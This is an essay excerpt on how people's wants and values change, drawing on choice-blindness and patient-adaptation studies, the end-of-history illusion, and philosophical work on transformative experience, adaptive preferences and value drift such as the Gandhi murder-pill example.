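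An experiment on moral opinions comes closer to showing that people can be wrong about the attitude itself. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies. When they turned back to the first page, a glued slip of paper had come off, which reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter read the answer back and asked the participant to explain it.

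Participants corrected, or later claimed to have noticed, 44 per cent of the reversals of general principles and 50 per cent of those on current issues. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said. Participants with more extreme answers were more likely to object, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale.

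These people may still have had real opinions. Someone can care about both privacy and stopping terrorists, and her rating only records which concern seemed weightier at that moment. If she then defends surveillance as a protection against terrorism, she may be giving a reason she had all along but had judged weaker, rather than inventing a value. She is wrong about how she had weighed the two ends, both of which may be terminal for her.

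Falsely believing that one holds an opinion can also help lead one to adopt it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people to rate Swedish political issues on a 100-point scale, using a tablet. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated these issues again a few minutes later, 73 per cent of the new ratings were on the opposite side from their original view. A week later 41 per cent still were, compared with 12 per cent for answers the tablet had not altered.

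People who accept an altered answer probably held the original view less firmly, so these figures exaggerate the effect. A fairer measure counts every altered answer, including those that people corrected. By that measure, opinions shifted by about 13 points after a few minutes and 5 points after a week. Strandberg and colleagues found that people who accepted an altered answer moved further if they had been asked to argue for it, and a second experiment with 232 people confirmed this. However, in the first experiment, people asked to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted them may have been easier to persuade. Across all altered answers in that experiment, giving reasons made no clear difference.

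Changes in preferences between faces seem not to last as long. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people like a rejected option more right after mistaking it for their choice. But Strandberg and colleagues report that when Taya and Gupta's team ran their own experiment with faces, the change had disappeared a week later.

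The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people have no direct access even to their present intentions and decisions, and have to interpret themselves much as they interpret others. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive Sensory-Access Theory and Conscious Intentions*, describes how Carruthers supports this with patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. In a well-known case, an experimenter flashes the instruction "walk" to only the patient's right hemisphere. The patient gets up and, when asked why, says he is going to fetch a drink. He sincerely reports an intention he did not have when he stood up, and to him this seems no different from ordinary self-knowledge. Carruthers infers that the feeling of direct access is no evidence that anyone has it. That is a fair point, but the case does not show that people with intact brains are usually wrong about what they intend.

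The experiments therefore give good evidence that people can be wrong about their reasons, but much less evidence that they are wrong about what they prefer. Strandberg's results complicate this, because a false belief about one's own attitude may later become true. If Ruth wants the promotion for the money but spends ten years telling her friends that she wants her colleagues' respect, she may come to want their respect.

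## Patients who adapt to illness

Ruth can at least examine wants she already has, but someone who wonders what she would want if her kidneys failed has to predict wants she may not have yet. Psychologists have tested such predictions by comparing what healthy people expect of an illness with what patients report.

Haemodialysis can keep people with kidney failure alive by filtering their blood through a machine, usually three times a week for about three hours each time. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, matched 49 American dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random times, usually once in each 90-minute period of the day. At each beep, they rated the mood they had just been in from −2 (very unpleasant) to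 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times. Because they rated their moods during the week, the results did not depend on how well they remembered it afterwards.

Both groups also read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how they would feel if it were theirs. Most of the healthy people imagined that they had already been on dialysis for at least a year, so they could allow for getting used to it. The patients then imagined that they had never had kidney disease.

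| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The sampled moods of patients and healthy people differed by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance, although the true difference might be as large as 0.3. The mood healthy people predicted for themselves on dialysis was 1.21 points below their actual mood. They predicted that an average moment would be unpleasant, but the patients found it pleasant.

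The patients also overestimated how much illness had reduced their happiness, even though they had lived through the change and had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average. They thought they would have been much happier if they had never fallen ill, and happier than the healthy people really were.

Only 35 per cent of the patients whom Riis and colleagues approached agreed to take part, and those who declined might have been more miserable. The researchers therefore asked many of them to fill in a short questionnaire about their usual mood. Those who did averaged 0.74, about the same as the patients in the study.

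All of this concerns how people feel, and a person can feel well while strongly wanting something. But mistaken predictions about feelings can distort choices. A healthy man who says he would rather die than live on dialysis may be underestimating how well he would feel on it. If so, he is like the agent who withholds penicillin because he thinks it causes pneumonia.

### How many months a colostomy costs

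A colostomy is an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste passes into a bag. Some patients keep it for life, while others have a second operation that restores normal bowel function. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients by post and 567 members of the public online. The patients included 100 who had had the second operation.

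They used a method called the time trade-off, which measures what people would give up instead of how they feel. As Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe it, the patients imagined that they had ten years left to live with a colostomy. They then said how much of that time they would give up to live the rest with normal bowels. Someone who would give up 30 of the 120 months values life with a colostomy at 90/120, or 0.75 of life without one. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, list the values for all three groups, which convert into months as follows:

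| | People | Value of life with a colostomy | Months given up out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 95 | 0.84 | 19 |
| Former patients | 100 | 0.64 | 43 |
| General public | 567 | 0.63 | 44 |

Surprisingly, former patients who had lived with a colostomy valued that life no more than people who had only imagined it. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered how they had felt and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must affect a person's life.

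But the former patients may have had a different experience. If they knew from the start that the colostomy was temporary, they had less reason to get used to it, and they may correctly remember a bad time. The current patients might also value their condition more highly because it is theirs, as some people do inside the experience machine. To find out whether former patients misremember, researchers have to question the same people before and after they recover.

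One team asked diabetic patients with kidney failure to rate their quality of life before and after a transplant. The patients' average rating was 5.23 before the transplant and 7 after a successful one. When they looked back five months after the transplant, they rated their earlier life at only 3.27, and at eighteen months they rated it at 3.05. The same people were judging the same period, so a difference between groups cannot explain the gap. Either they misremembered how they had felt, or recovery had changed what they counted as a good life.

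### Losses that last

In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas reached a much bleaker conclusion, that people who become disabled recover very little of the happiness they lose. He used a German and a British survey that had questioned large samples of people repeatedly for years, so he knew how satisfied they were before they became disabled. The German survey covered 679 people who became disabled, for about seven years before and seven years after. The British one covered 272, for about three and a half years before and five after. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another). Lucas told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, that "adaptation is not inevitable". By contrast, he found that most people who marry return to their earlier level of well-being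 within a couple of years.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also followed people who became disabled. They estimated that these people recovered about 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was, and described the figures as illustrative.

Lucas's method is better suited to measuring adaptation, because Riis and colleagues had no record of their patients' moods before they fell ill and used healthy people as a substitute. But the two results conflict less than they seem to. In the dialysis study, people's average moods for the week had a standard deviation of about half a point. The difference between patients and healthy people was therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation, and could plausibly have been as much as two-thirds, which is compatible with the smaller of the losses Lucas found. Healthy people, however, expected dialysis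 to lower their mood by about two and a half standard deviations, roughly twice Lucas's largest loss. This comparison is rough, because sampled mood differs from satisfaction with life and the illnesses differed too. It still suggests that a serious illness can make people permanently less happy, though by much less than healthy people expect.

People sometimes expect illness to be better than it is. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that patients in pain valued life with pain less than other people did. The researchers had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign, so a healthy person may fail to see how bad it is. A person planning for her future therefore can't correct her forecast by assuming that everything will turn out better than she fears.

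### Four explanations of a changed answer

When a patient's answers change after she falls ill, what she wants for its own sake may or may not have changed. In an online discussion of terminal values, one person wrote that a devastating turn of events had shown him that he really lived for closeness to other people and making the world more ideal. Someone replied with four other possibilities. His instrumental values might have changed, and he had mistaken them for terminal ones. His terminal values might have changed, in which case he had learnt nothing about his earlier ones. He might have the same terminal values but weigh them differently. Or only the language he used might have changed.

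The same four explanations could apply to a woman who says before an operation that she would give up 44 of 120 months of life to avoid a colostomy, and says two years after the operation that she would give up 19.

- Her means changed. She wanted an active life all along, thought a colostomy would prevent it, and found that it didn't.
- Her ends changed. She used to want an intact body for its own sake and no longer does.
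- Her weights changed. She still wants both an active life and an intact body, but the second now matters less to her than it did.
- Her use of words changed. She means something different by "a good life" or by "seven out of ten".

A simple model shows how hard it is to tell the first three apart. Suppose a month in normal health is worth 1 to her, with a share *w* coming from being active and the rest, 1 − *w*, from having an intact body. With a colostomy, she expects to keep a fraction *a* of her activity but has no intact body, so a month is worth *w* × *a*.

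| What changes | Value before (*w* × *a*) | Value after (*w* × *a*) |
|---|---|---|
| How active she expects to be | 0.84 × 0.75 = 0.63 | 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 |
| She stops wanting an intact body | 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63 | 1 × 0.84 = 0.84 |
| She wants an intact body less | 0.63 × 1 = 0.63 | 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 |

The numbers being multiplied are invented, but their products are the averages for the public and for current patients. All three changes produce the same answers, so we cannot tell from her answers alone which one took place.

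The time trade-off largely rules out a change in how people use words, because a month means the same to a patient as to anyone else. She may still picture a different life when she reads "colostomy", but that is a difference in belief. Mood ratings are more exposed to changes in how people use words. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of a patient who rates his health at 5 out of 10 and remembers it as 9 six months ago, but his doctor's file shows that he rated it 3 at the time. He has improved by two points or got worse by four, depending on which earlier rating we use. *It Must be Awful for Them* likewise reports that people's own health influences how they rate other conditions.

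Riis and colleagues concede that a dialysis patient might call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Loewenstein and Ubel describe a test of this idea. People with diabetes or emphysema, and people without, first rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients didn't rate these higher than other people did, as they should have if they had simply become more generous with their ratings, but they did rate their own illness higher. Patients also don't seem to be pretending to be happier than they are. In another study, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that the call came from their clinic and half that it was a general survey by a university. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life.

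A change in how people use the ratings cannot explain away Lucas's results either. If disabled people had become more generous with their ratings, he would have underestimated their losses. He also compared people's answers with those they had given earlier, so the comparison did not depend on their memory. But a fall in satisfaction does not show whether someone's ends have changed, because she may be less satisfied because she still wants what she can no longer have.

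The strongest evidence about means comes from an exercise that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, in which people recalled good and bad events in their own lives and considered whether their feelings had faded faster than they would have predicted. Afterwards they rated quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher. In another experiment, different people did the same exercise and then said how many months of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid one of four conditions. The exercise made no significant difference to their answers. So healthy people do have false beliefs about how they would feel, but correcting those beliefs does not make them much more willing to live with a disability. They may have other false beliefs, perhaps about what they could still do, or they may care about more than how they would feel.

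The patients' answers support the last possibility. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, colostomy patients have moods similar to other people's, yet the median patient would give up 18 of 120 months of life for normal bowels. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. Most of these patients clearly still want to be healthy, which rules out the simplest version of the idea that illness changed their ends. Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that people value the range of things they can do, even when a narrower range leaves them just as cheerful.

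But wanting to be able to do things may be instrumental too. A man may want working kidneys so that he can travel, and want to travel for its own sake. To find out whether he also wants working kidneys for their own sake, we could ask how many months of life he would give up for them if a portable machine already did everything a kidney does and he never noticed it. None of these studies included such a question, and none can rule out that people changed how much weight they give to their ends.

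### Expecting to stay the same

Most people never face dialysis, but the next ten years may also change what they want. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. Some described how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. The researchers then compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds expected with those that 40-year-olds remembered, since both groups were describing the same decade of life.

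At every age, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. This was true of their personalities, their tastes in things like food and music, and the importance they gave to Schwartz's ten values. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people believe they have finally become who they will be for the rest of their lives.

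Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on remembered change. The 40-year-olds may exaggerate how different they were at 30, so the 30-year-olds' forecasts could be right. This is a serious worry, given how the transplant patients revised their memories. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address it with a separate survey in which American adults completed a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. They reported that these adults had changed more than the participants in their own study expected to. But this check covered only personality, so it does not show that people misjudge how their values will change.

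The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10 and correctly believes that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If a researcher asks her for a single figure, her best forecast is the average, 5. The researcher then records a predicted change of zero, although her rating will in fact move 2 points up or down.

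Change in the average forecast: |5 − (3 + 7)/2| = 0

Average change: (|5 − 3| + |5 − 7|)/2 = 2

Comparing predicted with remembered change can make people look mistaken when they are not. The science writer David Berreby points out that someone can, without contradiction, expect to change a great deal over ten years and still answer "no" when asked, one at a time, whether their tastes in food, music, hobbies, friends and holidays will change. He adds that only one of the studies compared like with like, by asking people directly how much their personality had changed and how much it would.

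Another of the studies also seems to avoid Ellenberg's objection. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite musician in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the musician who had been their favourite ten years ago. A current favourite can fall in someone's ranking but cannot rise, so the possible changes do not cancel out as they do for the woman's rating of tradition. But the former favourite may also play worse than ten years ago, which would lower the second price.

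In 2022 Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura reported the same pattern of answers in the United States and, more weakly, in Japan. The original finding is therefore unlikely to have resulted from the kind of people who watch French television. The meaning of the pattern is still unclear, because a new sample can reproduce the original ambiguities.

If Ellenberg is right, people may not be biased, but they still don't know what they will value. The woman's forecast of 5 is the best she can make, but it is certain to be wrong. Examining her present attitude to tradition more carefully would not help her, because the events that will change it over the next ten years have not happened yet.

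### Rats that had never needed salt

An animal's want can also reverse within a day, even if the animal learns nothing new about the thing it wants. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment with rats that had never been short of salt. When a certain lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea straight into the rat's mouth. A different lever signaled sugar water. The rats began to approach the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

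The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that depleted their bodies of salt. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went to it at once and sniffed and nibbled it, much as they did the sugar lever. They had never been short of salt before. They had not tasted any since the drugs took effect, and none came out during the test, so they could not have discovered that it now tasted good.

If a rat could report its wants perfectly on the day before the injections, it would say that the salt lever signaled something disgusting. Its only memories of the salt would be of wanting it to stop. This report would be complete and true, but nothing in it would indicate that the rat would seek out the lever the next day. Natural selection has given rats a mechanism that makes saltiness attractive when the body lacks sodium, but until then the mechanism produces no want that a rat could notice.

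One might say that the rat's preferences never changed, because it always preferred salt when depleted and no salt otherwise. We can write this as a single utility function:

U(salt, enough sodium) = −1 and U(salt, too little sodium) = 1

Unlike the function Ana and Ben shared, this one has some content, since a biologist can measure a rat's sodium independently and predict which way the rat will go. But the function does not help the rat know itself, because the rat can learn only about its current state by introspection.

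People can crave salt in the same way. In 1940 two American doctors, Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter, described a three-year-old boy who ate salt straight from the shaker, though nobody had taught him that he needed it. His adrenal glands were failing, so his body could not hold on to sodium, and he died soon after a hospital put him on an ordinary diet.

Still, the experiment is only a limited guide to how patients adapt. The rats responded to a cue, and an animal can feel drawn to a cue without having anything like a considered preference. Mammals have needed sodium throughout their evolution, but evolution could not have prepared people for haemodialysis in the same way. Patients take months or years to adapt, and in that time they learn a great deal about their condition. Unlike rats, they can also learn from the experience of others. A woman facing a colostomy can talk to someone who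 has had one for ten years. The current patients in Smith's study might well be a better guide to her future wants than her own reaction to the idea.

### Sour grapes

One worry about relying on such patients is that they may have accepted their condition only because they had no choice. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called a preference adaptive if a person forms it, without noticing, because what she used to want is out of her reach. His model was the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those that people form by learning from experience or by deliberately training themselves to like what they can have. He was criticizing the utilitarian practice of judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a society could score well simply because people had stopped wanting what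 it denied them.

He proposed looking at what happens when the obstacle goes away. Someone who has learnt from experience that she prefers the country to the town should still prefer it when she is free to live in either. If her old preference returns as soon as she can move, she probably liked the country only because she was stuck there. This test works only if she still remembers what she learnt. Once the former colostomy patients had normal bowels again, they valued life with a colostomy as little as the public did, but they may also have forgotten what that life was like, in which case their change of view isn't evidence of sour grapes.

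The patients also differ from the fox in how they value what they lack. The fox belittles the grapes and would give up little for fruit he thinks is sour. Colostomy patients would give up a year and a half of life for normal bowels, and dialysis patients overestimate how happy healthy people are. If anything, the patients overrate health. Their good moods therefore don't depend on persuading themselves that health is worth little, and Elster's argument gives us no reason to discount what they say about living with their illness.

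We should discount a person's later view if they hold it only because the alternative is no longer available. Suppose Clara and Paul, both keen hikers, lose the use of their legs. Two years later, both say they no longer want to hike. Clara has become absorbed in painting, while Paul says hiking was always rather dull. A surgeon then offers them a treatment that would let them walk again, after a year of hard exercise that would leave time for little else. Clara thinks about it and decides she would rather paint. Paul signs up the same afternoon and starts planning hikes. He had sincerely believed hiking was dull, and that belief may have spared him two years of longing. But a health service that relied on his earlier statement would have concluded that the treatment was worth nothing to him.

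Clara would not have become a painter if she had kept the use of her legs, so her preference also comes from the accident. As with the miser's love of money, that origin is not in itself an objection. Healthy people's views have causes too, including never having had to find out what else they could enjoy. Whether Clara's earlier self should have had any say in her decision is a separate question, which arises whenever a choice or an accident changes what a person wants.

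Before the surgeon's offer, Clara and Paul gave the same report, and both may have fully believed it. Most disabled people never receive such an offer. We can ask them to imagine one, but their answers will be predictions about a life they are not living, like healthy people's predictions about dialysis.

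## Becoming a vampire and other choices that change what one wants

An accident changed what Clara wanted, but people also make choices that they expect to change them. L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019) describes a thought experiment in which Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You must answer at midnight, you will never get another chance, and you cannot change back. You would gain new powers but give up the sun. A friend who knows you well hated the idea of drinking blood but became a vampire anyway, and he is sure you would be happy too. When you ask him why, he says you have to become a vampire to understand.

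In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul also gives a version in which vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires and recommend it. This makes it easier to set aside the harm you might do to other people and ask which life you want.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences. Becoming a vampire would be both, and she thinks having a child, joining the army or emigrating can be too. People usually make such choices by imagining what each life would be like for them and picking the better one. Paul argues that this method can't give a rational answer when one of the lives is unimaginable. In a post for Oxford University Press, she adds that a person can't rationally refuse to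 become a vampire on this basis either.

### Not knowing what it is like and not staying the same

An unknown experience and a change of preferences are different problems, and a person can face either one alone. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit, cannot know how it tastes, but tasting it will not change what she wants from life. A reformed gambler already knows what it is like to live for the next bet. If he starts again, he will learn nothing new, but he will stop caring about much that he cares about now.

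Suppose becoming a vampire changed only your instrumental values. You would still want health and good company for their own sake, but you would seek blood because it kept you healthy and avoid the sun because it burned you. The problem of changed preferences would disappear, because you and the vampire would rank whole lives the same way and it would not matter whose ranking you used. The problem of unknown experience would remain, because if you want a pleasant life, you still need to know how pleasant a vampire's life is.

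Other people's reports can help us estimate the value of an experience we have not had. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It is reasonable to look. If reports differ, we can average them, as Richard Pettigrew suggests. If 40 per cent of parents value having children at 2 and 60 per cent at 4, a person who resembles them can expect a value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. But she has to know that she resembles them. Sarah Moss imagines that half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural cannot put her own chance of a miraculous experience at one half.

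Sometimes a person's choice doesn't depend on the part she can't know, which is what the experience will be like. In a model by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli, a person might give a weight of 0.4 to what her partner wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood is like. If her partner wants a child and the options are financially equal, each option gets half the weight for money, or 0.175. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, even if parenthood would feel awful, and not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425.

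In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) answers that such information does not tell people what they are choosing. We can tell a man who was born blind that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight, but he still won't know what seeing green is like. He would probably also lose some of his skill at getting around without sight, and he may want to understand what he would be giving it up for.

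The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, doubts that many people need this understanding to choose. He imagines a man whose crystal ball shows how happy and wealthy he would be as a father, how happy the child would be, and how his career would go. Bykvist would call the man a "texture fetishist" if he still could not decide because he did not know exactly how fatherhood feels. The crystal ball would probably be enough for most people, but someone whose two possible lives looked equally good might reasonably want to know more.

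Paul denies that we can separate the two problems in life-defining cases. She argues that a parent's preferences change because the parent discovers what it is like to love this particular child. She may be right about the cause, but information solves only one of the problems. Even if you knew for certain that you would love being a vampire, you would still have to decide whether that is a reason to become one.

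### Whose judgement counts

To isolate the problem of changed preferences, suppose you know all you need to about both lives and can put numbers on them.

| | Value to you now | Value to the self who lives that life |
|---|---|---|
| Stay human | 8 | 8 |
| Become a vampire | 2 | 9 |

You might now value life as a human at 8 and life as a vampire at 2, but value life as a vampire at 9 once you became one. Staying human is the better choice by your present values, but becoming a vampire is better if each life counts for what it is worth to the self who lives it.

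The vampires' enthusiasm supports changing only if the later self's judgement counts. Paul asks us to suppose that everyone who has a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards. That would be no reason to have one, since the operation itself produces the contentment. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses the same difficulty with defending a nudge on the grounds that the people nudged later approve. They may approve only because the choice changed their values. In our example, someone who stays human would probably be glad of that too, so later approval can favour both options.

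Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised the problem in a 2006 paper about what she called big decisions, which irrevocably change the core of what a person believes and wants. She described a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that the usual standards of rational choice apply to such decisions, because those standards assess a choice by the chooser's preferences, and the man's choice changed his preferences.

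In a draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) rejects the "Utility of Utility Solution", which is to ask instead which preferences one would rather have. He rejects it because the conflict returns among preferences about preferences. You might now prefer not to be someone who enjoys blood, but the vampire may be glad that she enjoys it.

Pettigrew wrote the book after a long struggle over whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes his own solution, which is to treat himself as a collection of selves with different values. The person choosing takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves want. If we leave out past selves and give your present self a weight of *w*, the two lives score:

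Stay human: 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8

Become a vampire: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Becoming a vampire is better only if 9 − 7*w* is more than 8, so *w* must be below 1/7. Your vampire self would have to count more than six times as much as your present self.

Pettigrew does not think that rationality fixes the weights. He suggests that a self should get more weight the more closely its memories, beliefs and values connect it with the present self. Vampires live forever, so if every year of your existence counted equally, your present self would get almost no weight. Pettigrew can give the vampire less weight because her values are so unlike yours. But he could reasonably allow one person to set *w* at 1/10 and another at 1/2, and they would then make opposite choices even though they were weighing the same values.

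The calculation also assumes that we can compare the two selves' scales. Utilities of this kind represent a person's choices, including choices between gambles. Like the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales, they have no natural unit or zero. If we double all the vampire's numbers, her choices stay the same, but her 9 becomes 18, and changing is now better whenever *w* is below 5/8. If we halve them, her 9 becomes 4.5, and changing is never better. We could also add 5 to all her numbers without altering her choices.

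Pettigrew tries to match the scales by finding intervals that are the same size on both. If avoiding an hour of toothache mattered equally to you and to the vampire, for example, it could be a common unit. We would still need a common zero, and it is hard to know whether a toothache matters equally to such different creatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul raised this difficulty in 2022. She also objected that Pettigrew treats a future self like another person, although someone deciding whether to have a child is deciding about her own life.

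### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes asking whether you want to discover what the new life would be like, instead of asking what it would be like. Your reason for becoming a vampire should be that you want to find out what it is like to be that new self, and your reason for refusing should be that you prefer to remain who you are. Paul thinks this explains why people who choose not to have children need not be making a mistake, even if they would have been happier as parents.

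Bykvist accepts the proposal for durian, where only the taste is at stake, but finds it less convincing for larger choices. Someone who said he joined a war to find out how fighting felt would sound frivolous.

His more technical objection starts from Paul's theory that the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to experience it. The value of discovering what parenthood is like should therefore depend on what it is like to make that discovery, which a childless person does not know either. Perhaps she can estimate it from other discoveries she has made, but then she could also estimate the value of parenthood itself from what she knows of love and sleepless nights, and she would not need to reframe the choice.

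Bykvist suggests that people may simply want to know what something is like, however it feels to find out. This is more plausible, but it makes discovery one more thing that the present self values and has to weigh against the rest. If curiosity raises the value you now place on becoming a vampire from 2 to 5, but you value staying human at 8, you still prefer to stay human.

Curiosity is also a poor guide to which new life to choose. Ulusoy (2018), in *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest While Keeping it Rational*, argues that a taste for discovery gives no reason to prefer one transformative experience to another, since it could be a reason to join the army as easily as to become a parent. *Choosing to be changed* adds that choosing for discovery alone leaves out moral reasons and a person's practical identity, the roles and commitments by which she understands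 herself. Paul agrees that moral values matter but replies that they often do not settle the choice.

### The pill that would make Gandhi want to kill

In an example of Yudkowsky's, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he does not want people to be killed. He would discover something new by taking the pill, and as a murderer he might be delighted with his choice, but neither fact gives him any reason to take it.

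Gandhi can want to keep his values purely as a means of keeping people safe. Suppose kidnappers will kill a thousand hostages unless he takes the pill, and if he takes it, they will lock him in a cell where he can't hurt anyone. Taking the pill is then the better choice by his present values.

Yoaav Isaacs argues that agents should choose this way in general, judging every option by the beliefs and utilities they have at the time, even if their later selves will want something else. This rule easily explains why Gandhi refuses the pill, whereas a weighted average of his present and later selves' utilities has more trouble. Suppose refusing is worth 0 to both selves, and taking the pill is worth −100 to Gandhi now. If the two selves have equal weight, the average favours taking the pill whenever the murderer would value his new life at more than 100. If Gandhi's present self has 95 per cent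 of the weight, the threshold rises to 1,900. Only a weight of zero for the murderer guarantees that Gandhi refuses. Pettigrew could forbid the pill on moral grounds, but then the weighting of selves would not explain the refusal.

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, makes a similar point with a "preference adjustment machine". It deletes every want that the world does not satisfy and creates strong wants for whatever is already the case, such as for the last dinosaur to have died on a Tuesday, if it did. Replying that people want to keep their current wants does not help, because the machine changes that want first. Everyone inside is completely satisfied, yet few people would think they ought to plug themselves in.

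Zinke does not oppose all such changes. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may do well to interest her in painting. Zinke considers a rule to satisfy people's actual preferences where possible and change them only where it isn't. But if only the amount of satisfaction matters, nothing justifies giving actual preferences this priority.

Judging only by present values has drawbacks too. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs. Many people admire him. But a fifteen-year-old who wants only to travel the world could use the same reasoning to make sure she never settles down, and we would hope somebody stopped her.

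### Tastes, ideals and small steps

Gandhi and the fifteen-year-old differ partly in what they want now. Bykvist, who loves fermented cabbage, wants to eat it in future only if he will still like it then. Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence. Ideals are not conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest in future even if he stops caring about honesty, and Gandhi wants people to live even if he stops caring whether they do.

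This distinction can change the value you put on becoming a vampire. You value it at 2 now, 7 points less than the vampire does. Suppose 5 of those points come from disgust at drinking blood. You would not feel this disgust as a vampire, and you want to avoid it only because it is unpleasant, so you should not have counted it. The other 2 points come from an ideal, perhaps that nobody should live on the blood of animals. Your corrected value for becoming a vampire is therefore 7, and by your present values you should still stay human, which you value at 8. On Pettigrew's method, becoming a vampire would score 7*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 2*w*, which is more than 8 whenever *w* is below 1/2.

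Much of what people fear about parenthood is like the disgust. A man who dreads giving up quiet weekends may want them only for as long as he enjoys them. If so, he can have a child without betraying anything he now cares about. But parenthood can also threaten an ideal. A doctor may believe she ought to spend her life treating strangers in war zones, and know that she would stop believing this if she had a child. Her choice is more like Gandhi's, although it wouldn't lead her to kill anyone.

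Education is harder to explain in this way, because it often changes ideals. A young woman may believe that wives should obey their husbands, and expect to lose this belief if she goes to university. Obedience is an ideal for her, because she wants to obey even if she stops seeing the point. Staying at home would better serve her present values, but most of us think she should go.

Slow changes in what one wants can be terrible too, so slowness may not be what makes education acceptable. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he could save lives with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. He then has slightly less reason to refuse a second pill on the same terms. Each self approves the next step, but the original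 Gandhi would have been horrified by where the steps lead. Ullmann-Margalit called it drifting when people make a big decision in small steps without noticing that they are making one, and people can drift into a long and happy marriage as well as into cruelty.

### Aspiring to a value

Agnes Callard gives a different account of how people can rationally acquire new values. Her book *Aspiration* (2018) describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. She does not love it yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She is there because she suspects that the music has a value she cannot yet hear, rather than for the chocolate or an easy grade. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate better ones. The student acts on what she can appreciate now, but regards it as a stand-in for the reason she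 will have once she has learnt to listen.

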